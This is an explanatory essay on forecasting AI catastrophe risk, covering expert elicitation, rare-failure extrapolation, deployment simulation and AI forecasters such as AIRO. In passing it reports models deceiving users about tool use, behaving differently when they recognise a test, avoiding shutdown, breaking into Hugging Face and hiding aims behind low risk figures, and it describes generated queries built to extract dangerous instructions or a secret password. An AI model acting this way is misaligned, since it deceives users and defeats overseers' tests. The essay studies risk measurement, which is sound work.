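An organiser can look for events in the next few years that would change people's estimates of long-run risk, instead of counting smaller incidents. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find such events. The researchers held hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then described events that would raise or lower the estimate, usually at three dates along the way. The result was a "conditional tree", in which each event changes the probability of the next. The researchers offered $1,000 for any interview that produced one of the most valuable questions.

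The team turned the interviews into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it happened. A question scores well if the forecaster is unsure of the answer and learning it would change the forecast a lot.

The score is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average. Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p:

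H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. Seeing it would raise her estimate to 30%, and not seeing it would lower her estimate to 5%. The entropy of her forecast, which measures her uncertainty, is 0.325 now and would average 0.2 × 0.611 + 0.8 × 0.199 = 0.281 after she learns whether the sign appears. Learning this should therefore remove about 14% of her uncertainty, compared with 100% for learning whether the disaster happens.

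The researchers compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

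A question nine times as informative as another may still remove little uncertainty. The most informative platform question, on whether researchers succeed in aligning very advanced AI, would have removed 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The most informative interview question for 2030 would have removed 3.55%. It was about whether AI systems would strip many people of basic powers, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The highest figure overall, 6.34%, was for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and society failing to respond effectively. That event would itself be a disaster, and forecasters may wait a long time to see one. Events closer to the catastrophe would reveal more, but they help less with the shortage of outcomes.

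The ninefold gain is also measured against a weak baseline, because platforms pick questions that people find interesting, not questions whose answers bear on extinction. The eight superforecasters spent no more than a minute on some of their forecasts. The main limitation is that the scores depend on forecasters correctly predicting how the answers would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as the questions resolve in 2030. Until then, the method identifies the questions forecasters expect to learn from, which may not be the ones that would make them more accurate.

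### Looking for a question that would end the dispute

Another study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recruited 22 people in 2023 and gave them eight weeks to find such questions together. Eleven were sceptical about AI risk (nine superforecasters and two experts), and the other 11, all experts, were concerned about it. The typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. Participants read, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position.

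A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. However, three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, which was not part of the project.

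Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end, each side could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms the other side used. But short summaries are a modest test of understanding, and some participants still felt that the other group had misread them.

The participants also made forecasts on 33 "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and expected the answer to reduce that gap to 21.48 points, or by about 5%.

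The figure is small partly because sceptics start from such low estimates. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Sceptics must therefore expect most news to leave their estimates roughly unchanged.

The concerned side's estimates could change more. In principle, the answer to one question could have closed the whole gap between the two sides. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 25% if a certain event happens and 0.1% if it doesn't, but one gives the event a 90% chance and the other 1%. Their overall estimates are 22.5% and 0.35%, and they will agree completely once they learn whether the event happened. The study found no question that came close to doing this. So the two sides disagree mostly about what near-term events would mean, or about what happens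 after 2030, rather than about which near-term events will occur.

Their other answers fit this. Both sides expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance on nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

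A set of cruxes might close more of the gap than a single one. If ten questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40%. But the participants did not forecast combinations of answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, notes that the cruxes are probably correlated. A model that can avoid shutdown is more likely to be able to build other AI systems, so the second answer would add less than the first.

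The study gives organisers some guidance on what to ask. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, so even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark scores would not settle which side is right about catastrophe. Sceptics placed more weight on demonstrations of harmful behaviour and the development of lethal technologies, while the concerned group placed more weight on progress in making AI safe. Most of the questions resolve in 2030. The Institute leaves open how much to trust the more accurate side's forecasts for 2100.

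Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observable events should trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. That trigger is sensible for forecasts of AI progress. For forecasts of harm, the collaboration suggests adding triggers about dangerous behaviour, since those are more likely to change the minds of people who doubt the danger.

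### Scoring people against one another

The methods so far require some outcome to score forecasts against. Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its distant questions, instead scores people on how well they predict the median forecast of another skilled group. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and believes that the other group is competent and has seen much the same evidence. She should then expect the group's median to match her own estimate, so she has a reason to think carefully and report 2%.

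Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested the method in a 2021 paper. On questions whose outcomes could be checked, people rewarded for predicting a skilled group's forecasts were about as accurate as people rewarded under an ordinary proper scoring rule. The researchers also used the method to estimate how different COVID-19 policies would affect deaths, although nobody can observe what the rejected policies would have done.

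These results show that the method can motivate effort, but shared mistakes remain a problem. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Suppose somebody at the time had good reasons to say 30%.

| Forecast | Squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3% | Brier score after AI succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
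| 30% | 0.077 | 0.49 |

The better forecaster would have scored worse under reciprocal scoring. If she had known what superforecasters tended to think, her best strategy would have been to report 2.3% and keep her reasons for disagreeing to herself. The organiser would then have seen close agreement and might have mistaken it for evidence. An organiser can at least record the disagreement by asking each person for both their own estimate and a prediction of the group's, though only the prediction earns a reward.

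Computer scientists have used crowd forecasts as a stand-in for the truth in a more limited way. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 forecasting questions to train language models, and half had not yet resolved. They trained a model on the crowd's forecasts for the unresolved questions, but tested the models only on questions with real answers. This is a good rule for human forecasters too, because other people's opinions can help to train or motivate them but can't verify that they are right.

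### Checking forecasts for contradictions

An organiser can also test whether a person's probabilities fit together, which requires no outcomes and no second group. A later deadline can't lower a probability, and a higher severity threshold can't raise it. Conditional forecasts must fit too:

P(disaster) = P(warning) × P(disaster if warning) + P(no warning) × P(disaster if no warning)

Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk of an incident at 1%, gives a warning sign a 50% chance of appearing, and says the sign would raise the risk to 10%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because a 50% chance of a 10% risk already makes the overall risk at least 5%.

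Forecasts that pass these tests can still have odd implications. The median forecasts from LEAP's experts for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply the following average risks per year, assuming no earlier catastrophe.

| Period | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

In both scenarios the median forecast doubles between 2050 and 2100, from 1% to 2% and from 5% to 10%, which implies that the annual risk falls by about half after 2050. An expert might argue that a world which survives until then will have learned to control AI, but the doubling may also reflect a preference for round numbers. An organiser could show experts the annual risks implied by their forecasts and ask whether they meant them. This check is best done on individual answers, because medians can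 combine different people's views.

Researchers can also compare forecasts at different thresholds. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI event with 50 deaths (or $100 billion in damage) by 2031 at about 15%. If probability fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the death toll (an exponent of 0.5), the chance of 800 million deaths would be about 0.004%. The experts' median forecasts of that toll for 2030 were roughly 20 times higher with slow AI progress and 250 times higher with rapid progress. They may think that a catastrophe would have causes that ordinary accidents lack, such as an AI system that sets out to kill people. In that case, counts of small accidents should barely affect their estimates of catastrophe. Or they may not have lowered their estimates enough as the death toll rose. Asking them about an intermediate threshold, such as 100,000 deaths, would help to distinguish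 these explanations.

Coherence is some evidence of care. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found in 2013 that combined forecasts were more accurate when they gave more weight to people whose probabilities fitted together. But coherence can't establish how high the risk is. Someone who gives every disaster a 0% chance is coherent. If one person gives 0.1% and 0.2% for an earlier and a later deadline, and another gives 10% and 20% for the same deadlines, both are coherent too.

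### Extrapolating from tests of a model

Developers can gather evidence on a particular model before releasing it. An ordinary test records only whether each query led to a bad answer, so 1,000 queries with no failures give the same result whether or not the model was close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate the probability that each query produces the bad answer. For example, a query might draw a refusal 9,999 times out of 10,000 and dangerous instructions once.

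Much of the risk lies in the few worst queries, so the method looks at how bad the worst query becomes as the number of queries grows. It has three steps:

- Convert each query's probability of failure p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
- Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
- Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter when the model has many more users.

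Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line for many distributions. A straight line means that the base-10 logarithm of the worst query's p shrinks toward zero by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. In this invented example the factor is two thirds, so the logarithm goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.7, −1.8 and −1.2.

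| Number of queries | Chance of failure on the worst query to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (observed in the test) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (observed in the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tried the method on its Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions. The researchers fitted the line to small samples of these queries and predicted the worst query in samples of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was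 too low 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts missed by less than one power of ten, the rest missed by at least 3.5 on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny, so a forecast can be off by a huge factor and still be very close in absolute terms. A smaller but more realistic test searched whole answers for a key term. In that test, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

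Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain mathematically why the method errs in both directions. When it uses the ten highest scores, as is usual, it tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer mistake. But it underestimates risk if the test misses a rare type of query on which the model fails badly. In one of their experiments, software had to cross a grid without hitting traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of them. A test set would contain 0.15 such layouts on average and the deployment set about three, so there is an 86% chance that the test has none and a 95% chance that deployment has at least one. The forecaster will therefore usually see no sign of the failure before deployment.

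They illustrate the effect with a language model that had to keep a password secret. Extrapolating the line gave a probability of about 35% that the worst prompt would extract the password, but the true figure was about 93%. To reduce such errors, they train the model so that its failures follow a straighter line. An early version of this training often worked by making the model fail more, since frequent failures are easy to predict, so they had to change the method to prevent that. The improved version made forecasts much more accurate in small experiments, but nobody has shown that it works on a leading model. They also caution that the economic cost of failures may have a heavier tail than the measures they studied.

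Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers break that assumption when they change their approach after a failure. The study's forecasts also extended to only about a thousand times as many queries as the test used, while a popular model answers billions. The forecasts are therefore most useful for ordinary use and fixed lists of attacks, and least reliable against inventive attackers.

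### Comparing forecasts with real use

Researchers can check a forecast of a model's misbehaviour soon after release, which they can't do with a forecast of catastrophe. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Before releasing a new model, they took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an older one, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. After release they counted again in real traffic. Using real conversations reduced the risk that the model would recognise a test and behave differently. When asked, a separate copy of the model labelled 99 to 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of simulated conversations and about 5% of real ones.

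Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, but this is limited evidence of accuracy. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so repeating the last model's rates would also produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than repeating those rates. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The largest error was a factor of 21. The researchers had predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and it did so in 35.2.

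Agents are harder to simulate because they act on outside systems. Running an unreleased model on real systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. The team instead had another model imitate the responses of tools and networks, and gave it the original code and records of past responses. A model asked to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. The simulation worked for OpenAI's internal coding tasks, but an agent that breaks into an unfamiliar company's network would soon take actions that the records don't cover.

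The simulation can also miss very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a version of the model with less safety training, in which harmful behaviour is more common. They estimated the rates of such behaviour for a small open model with a thirtieth of the samples that ordinary testing would need. Schwarzer and Niekum note that methods that seek out failures in this way need samples from every region where failures occur. If safety training itself introduced a new kind of failure, the less safe version might never show it.

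## Can AI forecasters supply the estimates?

A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, the Hindustan Times reports, while FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If AI forecasts are as accurate, organisers can ask far more questions about AI incidents and repeat them whenever the news changes. During 2026, AI forecasters roughly caught up with good human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, economics and current events. Their estimates of AI catastrophe are harder to assess because few of the questions they did well on involve similar events.

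### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is a program built around one or more language models. When it receives a question, it searches for news and data, then prompts a model to read the results and give a probability with reasons. Many programs do this several times, or with several models, and report the mean or median probability.

For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people whose bots had won prizes in tournaments for AI forecasters. The organiser gave entrants a template that searches a news service, tells the model to act as a professional forecaster and averages several answers. One of the most successful builders put most of his effort into improving his bot's research. The bot once gave a 90% probability to the answer "29 cities" after loading an image of a web page and counting the dots on it. Another bot read Ethiopian election results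 in Amharic, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose writer works with the company that made the bot.

Forecasters call everything around the model "scaffolding". *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. In a tournament in autumn 2025, the five best bots beat the same models without scaffolding by 5 to 11 points per question, while the leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. But the builders Dhawka and colleagues interviewed often added complexity that had no benefit.

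Builders can also test a bot repeatedly on past events, which they can't do with a human forecaster. They give the bot only information from before a certain date, see what it predicts, change its instructions and run it again. The danger is leakage, because the model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it through a careless search. The most trustworthy tests therefore use questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

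### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of this kind. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The market questions more often concern one-off events.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In April 2026 they led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July the gap had more or less closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached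 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* names systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI, a smaller company whose system came top. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, discards old or irrelevant material and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability.

"Parity" here means that a statistical test could not distinguish the systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. The Institute calculated that if both were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time for Cassi's system, 15% and 16% for xAI's, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. By convention, any figure above 5% counts as indistinguishable, so noisy data make parity easier to declare. A stricter test would set in advance how small a gap counts as equal, then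 show that the true gap is smaller. Cassi's result looks like real equality, but superforecasters could still have a modest lead over the other three systems.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from those answers to today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the Institute also lists the extrapolation as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. One reader of the Institute's 2025 results complained that the comparison was instead unfair to AI, because it set a single model against the median of many people. Cassi's system combines several models, so that complaint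 is now much weaker.

Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, but ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price along with each question. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every entrant that had enough settled market questions with that price. As of 11 August, 442 had scored worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have ranked near the top.

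A forecast of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity can't draw on a price from an actively traded market or a series of past values. Dataset questions also lack market prices, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on them in July, but each of these questions has a long series of past values. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* say that AI does best where data are plentiful and struggles where they are sparse.

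### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, is a second test with live human competitors. In the round that ended on 5 September 2026, AIs took first, second and fifth place. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. It beat bots from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

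As Aldous's simulations showed, the winner of a tournament is often not the most accurate entrant, and a small gap between first and fifth could be luck. Three AIs in the top five are harder to attribute to luck. The scoring rewarded whoever stayed closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can update its forecasts continually. Telling the Future calls such tournaments "exhibition results", and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July, from the older bot tournaments, that the best AIs would score about 31 against 36 for the top professionals, but reported that several people in the field thought the AI figure was too low. Together, these results put the best systems close to the best people on questions that settle within a few months.

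### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began using AI models to forecast catastrophic risks. Its paper *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), an online dashboard of probabilities from four leading models. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models, at most one per family, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

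The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four AI models every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard shows the four forecasts and their unweighted median, which is the average of the middle two.

The main questions are about an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, either from any cause or with AI as the proximate cause, at horizons from six months to 2100. Others cover whether AI will help to disempower humanity, and how much total harm will come from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents. An incident can meet a severity threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage alone, so a high figure for cyber incidents could mostly reflect economic damage. The launch announcement gives figures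 only for the catastrophes, and the cyber and misalignment forecasts are on the dashboard.

The table sets AIRO's medians from 10 September 2026 beside the answers that LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June.

| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
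| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Subtracting the AI figure from the total gives a rough estimate of the risk from other dangers. For 2050, this is 2.5% for the AI forecasters and 2.2% for the experts, so nearly all of the difference between their totals comes from their estimates of AI risk. Some of that difference may be due to timing, since the experts answered before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and the AI forecasters answered afterwards.

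For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two forecasts must therefore add up to 12%, and since neither can exceed 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Three models were thus fairly close together, with Opus 5 well below them, which makes the headline median sensitive to the choice of models. Suppose the middle two forecasts were 5% and 7%, and Opus 5 was replaced by a new model with a forecast of 7.5%. The median would rise from 6% to 7.25% even if nothing had happened in the world. To follow the risk over time, a reader can look at each model's own series or ask the Institute to keep running the old models alongside the new ones for a while.

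AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model predicts the best score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks assuming a higher or lower score. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. If that factor held on average for the upper half of possible scores, the factor for the lower half would be 0.58, because the two halves must average to the original forecast.

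### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over?

The Institute's case for taking AIRO seriously begins with ForecastBench, where AI systems now match superforecasters. But AIRO uses different models from the ones that did so, and Astral Codex Ten puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised forecasters. They may soon catch up, but the argument's other weaknesses concern the questions.

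Benchmarks that use the Brier score share its weakness on rare events. Suppose one question in a hundred is about a disaster, to which one system gives a probability of 0.5% and another gives 5%. If none of the disasters happens and the systems agree on every other question, their average scores differ by about 0.00002, which is negligible next to an average of around 0.1.

There is some evidence that more capable models are worse at forecasting extreme outcomes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) scored the same epidemic forecasts in two ways. The more capable models looked better when scored at a single, conventional threshold, but worse when scored across all thresholds, including very high ones. They recognised the signs of growth more precisely, but then put too much probability on very large outbreaks. This improved their forecasts when an outbreak did become very large, but made them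 worse in the more common cases when it didn't.

An invented example shows how scoring at only one threshold can hide this. Two models both give a 60% chance of more than 1,000 cases, but the weaker model gives a 5% chance of more than 10,000 and the stronger gives 25%. If there are 2,000 cases, both score 0.16 at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold the stronger model scores worse, with 0.0625 against 0.0025. The result may not extend to AI incidents, which may not grow the way epidemics do. But AIRO's questions use high thresholds, and a model with a good record on low ones could still have this fault.

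Tests of AI forecasters also cover much shorter periods than AIRO's forecasts, which run to 2100. A system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submission, and the Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, although competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

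AI forecasters are known to be weak at conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten, after talking to staff at the Institute, reports that about a year earlier AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones, as if they didn't quite understand the idea. The staff thought AIs had improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and the Institute's staff were preparing a benchmark to measure the gap. They also said that a model told to assume rapid AI progress is coming raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow. AIRO's factor of 1.42 may come from the same behavior, but the number alone isn't enough to tell.

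Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. Governments might restrict AI only after alarming accidents. A forecast that harm will be higher if governments restrict AI would then be correct, even if the restrictions themselves reduced harm. To study whether AIs can distinguish causation from correlation, the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay from that point many times to measure the decision's effect.

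AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of top forecasters who, in the summer of 2026, put a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. AIRO's risk figures could be too low if its models make the same mistake, or too high if they behave like the models in the epidemic study. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the benchmark results are a poor reason to prefer AIRO's 6% to the experts' 2%.

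The case for using AI forecasters is stronger for incidents that happen often. They can use past cases to estimate, for example, whether a developer will confirm a break-in by an AI agent within six months, or how many entries an incident database will add. Such questions also resolve soon enough to check how accurate the forecaster is.

### How independent are the models?

The other doubt is whether the four models' forecasts are independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The question set no deadline, and the models could not search the web.

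| Answers | Median | Mean | Middle 90% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |

The models learned from much the same writing, including published surveys of experts on this question, so their narrow spread doesn't show that the answer is well established. Surveys, experts or forecasters appeared in 18% of their explanations. Kauk suggests the 10% is plausibly an average of what people have written, further shaped by how developers trained the models to behave. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did.

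Correlated errors shrink the effective sample size. If the errors of AIRO's four models have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the four provide as much information as 1.3 independent forecasters, and 241 such models would provide as much as 1.4. Searching the web may increase the correlation, because a model looking for evidence on AI catastrophe will soon find other people's estimates, including LEAP's.

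More expensive models gave higher risk estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (the units in which companies charge for text) to 13.2% for one costing $16. Price is a rough guide to ability, so the increase could reflect better understanding of the risks, better recall of published estimates, or a tendency to overcommit to a trend, as in the epidemic study. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the ranges that models gave.

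AIRO's forecasters are also judging the risk from systems like themselves. This might help, since Kauk cites evidence that models can predict their own behaviour in simple tasks better than other models can predict it. It might equally make the estimates misleading, because a developer decides how its model talks about AI risk and has a commercial interest in the answer. A model with hidden aims would also have a reason to give a low figure, and readers could not detect this from the figure alone. A human panel is no more neutral about AI, but its members were not all trained by the same few companies.

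### Simulated expert panels

Some researchers use language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate probabilities for risk models. Like those for nuclear reactors, these risk models need a probability for every step towards an accident. An American study of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, took several hundred experts and several years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to building such models for AI.

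In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran Delphi studies with a language model instead of people. The model played five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another copy of it summarised their answers and reasons between rounds.

The researchers first tested the forecasters on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the forecasters to estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the remaining results. The panels lost most of their skill when the researchers withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, so they had been using what they knew about particular models. Successes on these benchmarks are common events, so the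 test doesn't show how well the panels estimate the probability of rare ones.

The researchers then repeated three human expert studies with simulated panels. In the first, experts had estimated an attacker's chance of developing malware with help from AI systems of varying ability. The study's two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. In the second study, on ransomware, the simulated panels followed the human experts on probabilities but not on counts, such as the number of attackers. In the third, on melting ice sheets, the simulated panels estimated about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two simulated panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

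Lorenz and Fritz accept that an AI forecaster can agree with people without being accurate. The disagreements are over how many attempts there will be and what happens decades ahead, which are the questions forecasters of AI incidents most need help with.

The personas added little variety. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panels exchanged reasons, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement after discussion is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. A range can be estimated by running several base models and keeping the first-round answers.

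### Repetition and wording

The strongest argument for AI forecasters is that an organiser can question them in ways no human panel would tolerate. In the ransomware study, both simulated panels estimated far smaller ransoms than the human experts did. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those victims pay $550,000. Most of the personas multiplied these figures and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, although the question was only about victims who paid. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, made the wording explicit and ran the panels again. GPT-5.1's estimates then stayed within 6% of the human median. They also reran the ice-sheet study with newer observations, which lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11 to 28%.

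The same approach could test the formats that may have distorted human estimates, such as percentages and MIT's five-level scale. An organiser could ask a model to estimate one risk hundreds of times in each format to measure how much its answer depends on the format. The results would be only weak evidence of how people respond, so a human panel would still need to test the most promising format.

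Repeating a question also measures the noise in a model's answers. Kauk asked every model the same question five times. Nearly half the variation among single answers came from rerunning the same model at the same setting, and averaging five runs cut that share to about 15%. An organiser needs to know how much a forecast varies between identical runs to judge whether a small weekly change is meaningful.

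Consistency is also easy to check, because a model will give an estimate for every deadline and threshold. AIRO's published medians pass the simple checks, since the risk rises with time and the risk from AI never exceeds the total. But the risk from other causes rises oddly fast after the first year. For the first 12 months, AIRO gives 0.04% to a catastrophe from any cause and 0.01% to one caused by AI, which leaves 0.03% for everything else. By the end of 2030 the remainder is 0.63%, which implies an average of about 0.18% a year after the first year, six times the first-year figure. It is hard to see why nuclear war or a natural pandemic should become six times as likely in late 2027. The models may be treating short periods as nearly safe, or subtracting one median from the other may be combining different models' estimates. The Institute could ask each of the four models separately to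 explain the discrepancy and get their answers the same day.

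## How can these estimates inform a decision about a model?

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk the release would add, but most of the estimates so far are of the total risk in the world. If the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 1.5% with the model and 0.3% without it, the release adds 1.2 percentage points.

### What a capable model adds to the risk of an epidemic

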